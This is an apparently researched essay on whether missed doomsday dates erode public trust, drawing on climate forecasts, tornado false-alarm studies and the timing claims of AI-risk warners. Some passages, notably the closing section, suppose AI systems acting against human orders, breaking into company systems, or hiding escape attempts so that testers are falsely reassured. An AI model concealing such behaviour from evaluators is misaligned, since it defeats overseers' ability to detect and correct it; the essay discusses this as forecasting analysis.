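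Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds. Collins reports in *Expert Political Judgment* that when an outcome surprised them, "foxes," who draw on many small ideas, moved about 59% as far as Bayes' rule required. "Hedgehogs," who apply one big idea to everything, moved 19% as far, and sometimes moved the wrong way. If the rule required a fall from 50% to 5%, a typical fox would stop at about 23% and a typical hedgehog at about 41%. Hedgehogs still did worse when Tetlock rescored the forecasts to allow for experts' excuses. The theory that superhuman AI will by default kill everyone and the theory that every warning is hysteria are both big ideas.

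The excuse that a prediction was only "off on timing" is sometimes true. A computer did become world chess champion, thirty years after Simon's deadline. But anyone who had relied on his date in 1957 would have been badly misled, and people usually need a warning to decide what to do by when. A forecaster who uses this excuse gives up the dated claim and keeps an undated one, which is only as credible as the other reasons for believing it. The excuse that a warning erred in the safe direction has a similar flaw, because caution can justify buying insurance against a 5% risk without justifying a claim that the risk is 50%.

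The skeptics are right, then, about a warning that no missed date can weaken. If a warner moves the date after each miss without losing any confidence, quiet years can't count against the warning, but nobody can use it to judge what to expect either. A warning can give a low probability without this defect, since even a 2% forecast slowly becomes less credible as quiet years accumulate.

### What to write down in advance

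A warner can avoid the charge only by setting the terms of the prediction before the date arrives. The most basic requirement is a time frame, and Econlib (2015) quotes Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* as saying that "a forecast without a time frame is absurd." The warner also needs to name an event that outsiders can recognize, give a numerical probability, and state any condition in a form that someone else can check, which rules out Wald's "unless immediate action is taken." The requirement that warners meet least often is to say in advance how much a miss should lower confidence in the warning.

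The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks many AI forecasts are too optimistic, has scored his own predictions since 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard*, he gives each prediction a label such as "by 2018," "no earlier than 2019" or "not in my lifetime," and colors it green if it proves accurate, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. He also considered a paler blue for events that he correctly said wouldn't happen before a certain year but that still haven't happened years later. Skeptics who publish lists of other people's failed predictions could test their own doubts in the same way, since events could prove a prediction of "not in my lifetime" wrong.

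A testable AI warning might give a 60% chance that by the end of 2036 an AI system acting without human orders will cut off power to at least a million people for a day, with half of that chance falling before the end of 2031. The forecast lapses if a named treaty comes into force first, and a named outside group will judge the result. If 2031 ends with no such outage and no treaty, the chance of an outage in the next five years is the remaining 30% divided by the 70% chance originally given to no outage by then, or about 43%. The researcher can publish that number now. If they still say 60% in 2032, they will have to show what they have learned since.

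## What have missed dates cost in public trust and political influence?

Hardly anyone has measured how much missed dates reduce trust in the people who issue warnings. Skeptics often say missed dates have destroyed that trust, and many people who issue warnings fear the same. The best measurements come from weather warnings, where false alarms lower trust a little and may lead to more deaths. For climate and AI, the evidence is mostly interviews, polls on slightly different questions, and the fears of people who issue warnings.

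Rode and Fischbeck counted expired climate forecasts. In their university's press release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), Fischbeck compares repeated misses to the boy who cried wolf, and Rode says they "can undermine the public's trust in the underlying science." They suggest this could happen when a scientist predicts that the sea will rise and someone else adds a flooded city for effect. If the city then protects itself, people may blame the scientist when the flood doesn't come. That is plausible, but Rode and Fischbeck counted only forecasts and search results and did not ask anyone about trust.

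Scientists can misjudge what damages their credibility. *Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, discusses the fear that campaigning for climate policy will make the public trust them less. It cites experiments in which campaigning mostly did not reduce trust, although support for specific measures sometimes did.

### What people who see little urgency say

Pew Research Center's *Why Some Americans Do Not See Urgency on Climate Change* (2023) is based on half-hour online interviews with 32 adults. None considered climate change a top priority for the government or thought humans were the main cause of warming. Most found claims of a climate crisis exaggerated, and many said such claims made them suspicious of the speaker's motives. A woman in her thirties from the Midwest said that hearing the Earth will end in five years makes her more skeptical about where the information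 comes from. She was objecting to the size of the claim and didn't say that an earlier one had failed.

Only one of the published quotations mentions a prediction whose date had passed. A man in his fifties from the Southwest had been watching 2009 footage of John Kerry and other senators, and he recalled them saying that not one polar ice cap would be left by 2013 or 2014. He called this a lie and said that "the American people over time have been lied to." The forecasts that politicians were repeating in 2009 were about summer sea ice in the Arctic, so the claim he recalled was exaggerated, but the actual forecasts also failed.

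This man plainly held the missed date against the people who had announced it. But he was one of 32 people, and Pew Research Center cautions that the quotations don't represent any larger group. The moderators' guide covered beliefs about climate change, sources of information, local environmental problems and extreme weather. Past predictions were not among its main topics, so some of the others might have had a lot to say about them if a moderator had asked.

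The interviewees were more open to hearing from climate scientists than from the news media, and several suspected politicians of using the issue for money or votes. If missed dates have reduced this group's trust in anyone, politicians and journalists have probably lost more of it than scientists have.

Pew also asked a national sample in 2022 how much they trusted climate scientists to give full and accurate information. A majority, 54%, had a great deal or quite a bit of trust, 22% had some, and 23% had little or none. Among people who saw no evidence that the Earth is warming, 67% had little or no trust. Distrust and disbelief went together, but a single survey can't show which came first or whether trust fell after a missed date.

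Pew's polls on concern go back further and are split by party. According to The Journalist's Resource, the share of Democrats who called climate change a major threat rose from 58% to 78% in the ten years to August 2022, while the share of Republicans stayed at about 23%. Concern is not the same as trust, but this period includes the years when Gore's and Wadhams's dates for an ice-free Arctic passed and Prince Charles's 96 months ran out. If missed dates generally wore down public concern, it should have fallen, but it didn't fall in either party. These polls can't rule out, however, that Republicans' concern would have risen too without the false alarms.

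An experiment could measure how missed dates affect trust, but nobody seems to have shown people Gore's Arctic date or the IPCC's error about the Himalayan glaciers and measured how far trust falls. *Preregistration* (2026) describes a plan to test the opposite effect, using 20 messages meant to increase trust in climate scientists, chosen from more than 100 proposals. One message is an edited news article showing that old climate models were remarkably accurate despite some flaws. Participants will rate climate scientists on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers will compare the ratings of people who received a message with those of people who read about neckties, baseball or dancing instead. The researchers had collected no data when they published the plan in April 2026.

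A fall in trust could affect people's belief in climate change. *Asymmetric Effects of Shifting Trust in Pro- and Anti-Consensus Climate Scientists* reports an experiment that gave people hypothetical information about how trustworthy scientists who accept or reject the consensus were. Changing people's trust in either group changed their belief.

### False alarms about the weather

Roughly three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the rate varies from place to place, so researchers can study how false alarms affect casualties. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analyzed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate (a typical difference between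 areas) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

This is the strongest evidence that false alarms do serious harm, because it is based on casualties rather than opinions. But Simmons and Sutter only inferred from the deaths that people ignored warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways their statistics missed.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, asked residents of the southeastern United States how they respond to warnings and found no such pattern. Neither the actual false-alarm rate in their county nor the number of warnings predicted whether they took shelter. Most residents thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. Surprisingly, people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. What people report in a survey can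 differ from what they do during a warning, so this doesn't refute Simmons and Sutter. But it makes their result harder to explain by saying that residents keep track of false alarms.

Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, Washington, where an evacuation alarm went off falsely several times. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited for residents, until he found that "nobody's coming up." One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew waiting was probably the wrong decision.

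Jared LeClerc, a psychologist at the University of Washington, tested the effect in a laboratory by having students play the manager of a company that salts roads (LeClerc 2014, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*). On each of 60 nights, they saw a temperature forecast and, except for one group, a computer program's advice on whether to salt. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. LeClerc varied how readily the program advised salting, and some of the students who got advice also saw the chance of freezing. At the end of each simulated month, the students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6. The analysis covered 354 students.

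| Program advises salt when the chance of freezing is at least | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed, out of 18 | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Trust generally rose slightly as false alarms became rarer. Among all students who received advice, it averaged 2.33 with the most false alarms and 2.76 with the fewest. Students followed the advice most closely at the two middle settings, and less closely when the program almost always advised salt or when it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. A forecaster who withholds warnings to avoid false alarms can therefore lose influence too.

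*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports the experiment. Reducing false alarms slightly, from 64% to 60% of the program's recommendations, made no significant difference to the students' decisions or to how closely they followed the advice. Stating the probability improved both. At the 20% setting, it cut the average expected cost of a student's decision from about $1,050 to $991 a night, when the best possible figure was $920. Trust at that setting rose from 2.42 to 2.83, but the statistical evidence for this increase was weaker.

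Another of LeClerc's experiments is more worrying for forecasters. Students who saw a series of inaccurate forecasts before a series of better ones did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

### From the next storm to the next century

These results apply only partly to warnings about the coming decades. The students saw 60 outcomes in a single session. Someone who heard Gore talk about the Arctic in 2009 had to wait at least five years for one outcome, and may have forgotten the forecast by then. A storm warning also comes from one agency that people hear from repeatedly. Warnings about climate and AI come from scientists, politicians, campaigners and company employees, so a listener has to decide whether one person's failed prediction should count against another person.

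All this suggests that missing a distant date should do less damage than a false weather alarm, but other differences point the opposite way. Climate skeptics keep lists of failed predictions to argue that climate change is a hoax, which nobody does with false tornado warnings. Someone like the man from the Southwest can first hear of a prediction years later, when he learns that it failed. Heeding a climate warning can also mean higher energy bills for decades, while heeding a tornado warning takes half an hour in the basement, so people have more reason to resent a false climate warning.

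In LeClerc's experiment, 53% to 68% of the program's recommendations were false alarms, so even its worst version was right about a third of the time. But warnings that civilization would end by a given date have been wrong every time, and the experiment doesn't show how people react to a source that has never been right.

Weather research supports two modest conclusions about longer-range warnings. False alarms can reduce trust without destroying it, and a stated probability helps people use a forecast that will often be wrong. Simmons also gives a reason not to assume that withholding a warning is the safe choice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning. Simmons saw merit in having fewer false alarms, but his study with Sutter had found that the number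 of false alarms and the amount of notice affect casualties about equally, so improving one at the expense of the other gains very little.

### Ranges, words and numbers

Some ways of admitting uncertainty raise trust and others lower it. In a study described in Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and three colleagues showed a sea level prediction to a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. One group read only that the sea would rise by about 4 feet in the next 100 years. Another also read that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. Adding the range increased the share of people with high trust in the scientists by 7.9 percentage points.

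Half of the participants then read that storm surges could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways. This erased the benefit, and the share with high trust fell to 4.9 points below that of people who had read only the single estimate. Both results held for Democrats and Republicans and at every level of education.

Scientific American's *To Encourage Climate Action, Talk Up the Benefits of Adaptation* reports the study's conclusion that describing only the worst outcomes may not work. This is awkward for campaigners, because the worst case makes the strongest headlines, and for honest scientists, because storm surges do make the damage hard to predict. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, the researchers advise weighing each kind of uncertainty separately instead of treating uncertainty in general as a strength or a weakness.

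Howe and her colleagues measured trust right after people read the prediction, so they could not measure how trust changes if the sea later rises by more or less than the predicted range, which is when a forecaster's credibility is at stake.

*When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, measured credibility after the outcome. In the first experiment, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. An expert described the chance that lava would travel 3.5 kilometres as "unlikely," as "20% likelihood," or as both in either order. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had gone that far. The expert lost credibility in every group, but lost most after saying "unlikely" and least after saying "20% likelihood." Writing "unlikely (20% likelihood)" was significantly worse than giving the number alone.

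An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so the expert had made no mistake. But people tend to hear "unlikely" as "it won't happen." In related experiments, researchers showed people a chart of possible outcomes and asked them to complete a sentence about what was unlikely. Participants tended to choose a value higher than any on the chart. This is a problem for the IPCC, which uses "unlikely" for anything up to a 33% chance.

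A missed warning is the reverse of this experiment, in which someone calls a harm likely and it doesn't happen. Numbers seem to protect credibility less in that case. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers found no significant difference in lost credibility between numbers and words when an event forecast as likely didn't happen. Someone who says a disaster has a 70% chance of happening by 2030 makes a claim readers can score, but shouldn't expect much more forgiveness than someone who calls it likely.

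### What people who warn about AI fear

AI researchers lost some of their funding in the 1970s partly because promised results had not arrived. People who warn about AI are more afraid of losing their audience. In interviews by the journalist Garrison Lovely, published in *MIT Technology Review* in December 2025, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and the computer scientist David Krueger worried about what would happen if short timelines turned out to be wrong. If prominent people say AGI is two or three years away and it doesn't come, the public may stop listening to everyone who warns about AI, including those who never gave a date.

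Their fear is reasonable, but they were predicting a loss that had not yet happened. The best-known short timelines named 2027 or later, so their dates had not passed by December 2025. The setback by then was GPT-5's launch, which disappointed people who expected something close to AGI.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned that AGI was near wanted to slow the industry down but have already sped it up. By his account, their warnings gave the AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He thinks the hype is part of the reason Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was so aggressive in his dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the government use the company's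 AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop, and Hegseth signed a contract with OpenAI instead.

Marcus also fears that nobody will listen when real AGI arrives, a worry close to Toner and Krueger's. But while they fear that officials will stop believing the warnings, his main complaint is that officials did believe them, at least about how powerful AI would be, and panicked. Both can be true, but only of different people or at different times.

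It is hard to tell how much of the companies' power came from the warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic advertised their own products, and customers paid billions of dollars for them. The Pentagon could learn what a language model does by using one. Marcus makes a stronger case that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as cybercrime and fake pornography, although he does not measure that effect either.

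His premise that the forecasters oversold AI has held up less well. He wrote in the summer of 2025 that timelines of two to three years didn't "pass the sniff test," and listed basic things that language models got wrong. By November 2026, METR had found that AI was speeding up AI research. AGI had not arrived, so the most aggressive timelines may still prove wrong, but they look much less absurd than they did when he wrote.

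### September 2026

In August 2025, two White House advisers said warnings of imminent AGI were wrong. Thirteen months later, Coxon's resignation posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, which suggests that the warnings had not permanently lost their audience after the disappointments of 2025.

The surge doesn't show that missed dates are harmless. Most of those 100 million people had probably never read *AI 2027* or followed the argument over GPT-5, and people can't lose trust in a forecaster they haven't heard of. Coxon also had new evidence, since AI models had broken into real companies' systems that summer, and visible harm makes an alarm easier to believe whatever the record of earlier alarms. The surge does show that one insider and a few alarming incidents can quickly win back whatever attention missed dates had lost, which is more recovery than LeClerc's students showed.

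View counts also don't measure agreement. The posts reached people who were frightened, curious or convinced that Coxon was a crank. Unlike a view count, a poll that asked the same question in the summer of 2025, in August 2026 and again that October could separate a lasting rise in concern from a few weeks of interest.

The critics' response does show political harm, but AI's own missed dates were not the main cause. Issues & Insights and Trump both answered the warnings about AI by citing old warnings about the environment. People who had never spoken about the climate were held responsible for what Paul Ehrlich and Greta Thunberg had said. It is unknown how many readers found this persuasive, but it gave politicians a way to reply without discussing AI.

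### A reason or an excuse?

Perhaps people who cite failed predictions would oppose the policy anyway, and use the predictions to defend their view. Trump's posts fit this explanation, since he called the fear of AI a hoax a week before he brought up failed climate predictions. But he may have had the predictions in mind before he posted about them, and his first posts had already compared the fear of AI to global warming.

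In Changemakr Asia, researchers describe an international study in which political orientation was among the factors most strongly linked to trust in climate scientists, with conservatives trusting them less. Missed dates can't easily explain that gap, since the same dates passed for everybody. Conservatives may have heard about the missed dates more often, because the outlets that print lists of failed predictions are mostly conservative, but their politics would then be the reason they saw the lists.

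People who dislike a policy can also come to distrust the science behind it, even when no prediction has failed. A man in his twenties told Pew that "people who are alarmist tend to want really drastic policies," and that this made him disbelieve the other things they said. An experiment by Risa Palm and colleagues, cited in the *Preregistration*, similarly found that people who read that they or their government needed to act differently on climate trusted climate scientists less afterward.

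Yet climate skeptics can change their minds. Penn's Computational Social Science Lab describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 1,000 of them to read either an article about climate change or an unrelated one. The climate article moved their beliefs toward the scientific view by more than 0.2 standard deviations, roughly enough to take someone from the middle of the group to the 58th percentile. Climate advocates had expected it to have no effect. If one article can do this, an article about a failed prediction can presumably make people less concerned.

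Prior politics probably explains most of the gap between the parties, while missed dates explain more about the views of people who had no firm position. Even when a missed date changes nobody's mind, it can give opponents of a policy an argument that its supporters find embarrassing to answer. The House chairman who accepted Patrick Michaels's attack on Hansen's forecast in 1998 may already have been inclined to agree, but the attack still gave him an argument against climate policy.

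Someone who cites the IPCC's glacier date only because he hates carbon taxes is using it as an excuse, but it can still be a good argument, because the date was wrong. To find out how often missed dates change people's minds, researchers could ask participants about climate policy first, then show half of them a failed prediction. If supporters of the policy lose as much trust as opponents do, the failed prediction is a reason for the loss, but if only opponents lose trust, it is mostly an excuse.

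## How do people who warn about AI state timing now, and what does each way risk?

People who warn about AI handle timing in five main ways. Some refuse to give a date, and others argue that the date matters little. Some give a probability over a period, and others report the spread of expert opinion. The rest say that action should depend on what AI can do, whatever the year.

### Giving no date

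The best-known case against giving dates is an essay by Yudkowsky (2017), *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It opens with a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky attributes this to fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, because people would keep disputing the signs until somebody had built it.

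He also thought timing was almost impossible to predict more than a year or two ahead, even for the people doing the work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one.

At a conference where famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively, one saying that a robot couldn't put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. It was a good question, but people who are sure that AGI is near would find it just as awkward.

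A commenter on the essay compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. So a forecaster who has said "twenty years" for decades may have made no mistake, but listeners can't tell that forecaster from one who knows nothing.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave no timeline in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, either. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent two decades mainly on technical research. MIRI (2025) describes a later turn to "raising an alarm," with the book at the center of that year's efforts. The title gives a condition but no date, so the warning can't fail just because a year passes. But it could be proved wrong only if someone built superintelligence and people survived, and a government can't tell from the title whether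 it has three years to act or thirty. Yudkowsky did give a date in the year he published the essay, when he made his bet that AI would end the world by 2030.

Some of the essay's predictions now look doubtful. Yudkowsky expected any general panic to start by coincidence, from something like a Hollywood movie, and to focus on fairly trivial dangers. He also expected the heads of major AI groups to keep ridiculing fears of extinction until the end. But the panic of September 2026 followed a researcher's resignation and was about extinction. Days earlier, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said AI was entering a scary, uncontrollable phase, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). More than half of the AI researchers in a survey covered by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favored slowing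 or stopping development of the most advanced AI. If AGI is close, the alarm has been louder than Yudkowsky expected, although people still dispute it.

### Arguing that the date matters little

Stuart Russell compares AGI to a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth decades from now. Nobody would suggest waiting until the year before impact to think about it. An older version, which Yudkowsky credits to Russell, has aliens landing in 30 years. David Krueger also argues for starting early because international coordination may itself take decades. According to Obsolete, Helen Toner told the journalist Garrison Lovely that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, a lot of people should already be working on it.

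Toner has also pointed out how far the debate over dates has moved. Toner wrote that it was once bold to claim human-level AI might arrive at any time in the first half of this century. One 2016 post took 8,500 words to justify a chance of more than 10% by 2036. Expecting advanced AI in 10 or 20 years counted as a "short" timeline then but would count as a long one today. Someone who dismisses the danger because AGI is twenty years away is therefore conceding a claim that people worried about AI once had to prove.

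A reader objected that timelines had shortened mainly in tech circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs, and they had laughed. The objection fairly limits Toner's observation, though the physicists' laughter is weak evidence of what AI will soon be able to do.

A bigger problem with the asteroid comparison is that everyone in the story accepts that the asteroid will hit, because astronomers can calculate its orbit. Many skeptics doubt that AI will ever try to kill anyone, and the comparison gives them no reason to change their minds. The date also affects which precautions make sense. If the danger is thirty years away, a research program is still worth having, but the temporary ban on improving AI that Coxon thought might be necessary would be much harder to justify.

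An argument that avoids a date still needs a rough period, since nobody would prepare today for an asteroid due in ten thousand years. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter replied that the chance for any given decade should start far below 1%, and that there was little or no evidence to raise it. The claim about evidence is weaker now, because METR has since found AI speeding up AI research. But the disagreement was about the right question, which is how likely superintelligence is within a stated period.

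### Putting a probability on a period

In his reply to Coxon, Evan Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," that is, by September 2036. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also included his caveats. He considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

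Few news outlets kept all of this. Fox Business and GDN Online did, and GDN Online also noted that Hubinger hadn't explained how AI would kill everyone. Maxwell (2026) dropped "more than" from the headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. CBS News left the ten years out of its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, kept a time frame but no probability, summarizing the industry's warning as being that AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade." Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) changed the estimate to a "non-zero chance," which could also describe a chance of one in a billion.

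The worst version was the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. It combines statements by Coxon, who gave no number, and Hubinger, who didn't say 2030. Chen's summary below it attributes both statements correctly, but only the headline is likely to end up on a list of failed predictions in 2031.

Hubinger made some of this easier by giving only a lower limit. Someone who says "more than 10%" could believe 11% or 60%, and readers will remember the 10. He also gave no reasoning that would let an outsider work out what should raise or lower the number.

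People outside the labs also hear such a number differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that a 10% estimate inside a lab can be shorthand for great uncertainty. To everyone else, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The public's alarm is reasonable if Hubinger believes the number. If he only means that he is very unsure, he should say that.

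The same article lists other prominent people's estimates of different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The article gives no date for either estimate, so neither can be compared directly with Hubinger's.

### Reporting the spread of expert opinion

A survey draws on many people's judgment instead of one person's. In the largest one with published figures on timing, AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Together, they forecast a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts also asked when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the 50% date for that was 2116.

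The two milestones are nearly identical, yet the dates are 69 years apart. Yudkowsky had complained about a similar gap in an earlier survey, which he took as a sign that the researchers couldn't estimate either date. A commenter suggested instead that researchers asked about occupations had to date several specific jobs first, and then felt obliged to put "all occupations" later than each of them. Either explanation is a reason not to rely on the year.

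The 2023 survey's question about extinction has no date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes it as asking for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Campaigners and skeptics can therefore each accurately quote the figure that suits them.

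Expert opinion also changes quickly. In 2022, experts gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, they gave the same odds for 2047, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. Experts also disagree widely. The same review reports that when they were asked in 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter said about 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less.

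The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent figures from a panel of AI experts surveyed in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI is more careful than most. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

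Multiplying these figures by 80% gives the chance without the "if":

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Approximate chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall figures are rough because they combine medians from different questions, but the 50% date is clearly some years after 2050. Even the institute's professional forecasters dropped the condition in their own heading, which gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050."

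An earlier round had a worse problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress, then reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. Expecting 23% of colleagues to choose a scenario is not the same as giving it a 23% chance.

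The panel has underestimated short-term progress. In the spring of 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reported that AI's benchmark scores had outpaced most forecasters' expectations. This is a reason not to treat the experts' median as the cautious choice, though it doesn't prove that 2050 is too late.

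The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 gives no date for AGI or for a loss of human control. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the work, and more than 100 experts contributed. The report treats a slowdown, steady improvement and sharp acceleration as all plausible up to 2030, and it describes experts as divided over how likely a loss of control is. This avoids the risk of a failed date, but officials can quote the slowdown to justify doing nothing or the acceleration to justify emergency powers.

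### Tying action to capabilities

AI companies' safety frameworks tie warnings to what AI can do rather than to a date. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold for AI that improves AI. A model crosses it if it allows the company to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI also lists an earlier sign, a superhuman AI research scientist. The company assesses its models against the threshold, and if one crosses it, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards.

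Skeptics and people who fear AI could both accept such a rule, because it imposes almost no burden if progress stalls and applies sooner if progress is faster than anyone forecast. It is also an attempt at the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thought impossible, since the company says in advance what should count as one.

Commenters on his essay had suggested something similar in 2017. One proposed asking AI researchers to name their personal fire alarm, and another replied that they should also say how much advance warning it would give. The main weakness of thresholds is that they may give too little warning. Three months at five times the 2024 pace amounts to fifteen months of progress, so a company that waited for the full measurement could find out very late. And if safeguards take two years to develop, somebody still has to predict, two years ahead, the date when the threshold will be crossed.

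The safeguards may also not exist. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. A rule to stop until it has such a plan will come under heavy pressure if a rival keeps going. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI also does its own scoring and can rewrite the framework, so outsiders have to trust the company when it has the most to lose by stopping.

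Forecasters can help by estimating what would follow a given test result. METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times as fast as in recent years if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. A company could use such forecasts to estimate how much time it would have after a warning sign. If AI did not reach that level by 2027, the forecast would no longer apply, but it would not be discredited.

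### What climate scientists have that AI forecasters lack

Some of these practices resemble the IPCC's. Hubinger's number serves the same purpose as a likelihood term, the International AI Safety Report is an expert assessment, and capability thresholds are conditional, as projections are. The AI Futures Project's published and revised distributions also resemble the IPCC's ranges. But the IPCC requires high confidence before it states a probability, and that rule would have excluded Hubinger's estimate from an assessment.

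AI forecasters have no agreed physical model. A climate scientist can roughly estimate warming from the added forcing with one line of arithmetic. AI forecasters can extend trends in computing power or in the length of tasks that AI completes, but no accepted equation connects those trends to AI disobeying people, let alone killing them. Yudkowsky complained in 2017 that most talk of AGI being near or far rested on "no models." People have since built models, but some of the most important numbers in them still come from personal judgment.

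They also don't agree on what they are forecasting. A degree of warming means the same thing in every study, but in the 2023 survey, two descriptions of machines that surpass people at work drew forecasts 69 years apart. Toner avoids the term AGI because experts use it in such different ways. "Doom" is even less precise, since it can mean extinction, a permanent loss of control or some other very bad outcome.

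Climate modelers can check projections made decades ago, while AI forecasters mostly have recent ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which people forecast a single year of progress. Such surveys are a good habit, and the record will grow. But success at predicting next year's benchmark scores is little evidence that someone can predict an AI takeover ten years from now. A common definition would be quicker to get than a long track record, because forecasters only need to agree on one.

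### One sentence rewritten

Coxon attributed the belief that "AI could kill us all by the end of the decade" to his colleagues. Here is how someone who held it might state it, with invented numbers:

> If a leading company hands most of its AI research to AI before the end of 2028, I think there is a 10% chance that AI acting against human orders will kill at least a billion people by the end of 2030. I give the handover a 50% chance. I will halve the 10% if independent testers with full access find that AI tries to escape human control less often as it becomes more capable. On December 31, 2028, I will publish a new estimate, whatever has happened.

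The forecast event is a billion deaths because survivors could confirm it, and an AI that killed everyone would pass that number first. The condition has its own probability, so the overall risk from this route is 50% of 10%, or 5%. If no company hands over its research by the end of 2028, the 10% forecast lapses, but the 50% forecast still counts against the warner. A reader who had equally trusted the warner and a doubter who gave the handover a 5% chance should then have only about 34% confidence in the warner.

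The hardest part of the warning to write is the evidence that would count against it. A sufficiently capable AI might hide its attempts to escape, and the tests would then be falsely reassuring. The testers therefore need full access, and a good result halves the estimate instead of reducing it to zero. Someone who warns honestly would also promise to raise the estimate if escape attempts became more common.

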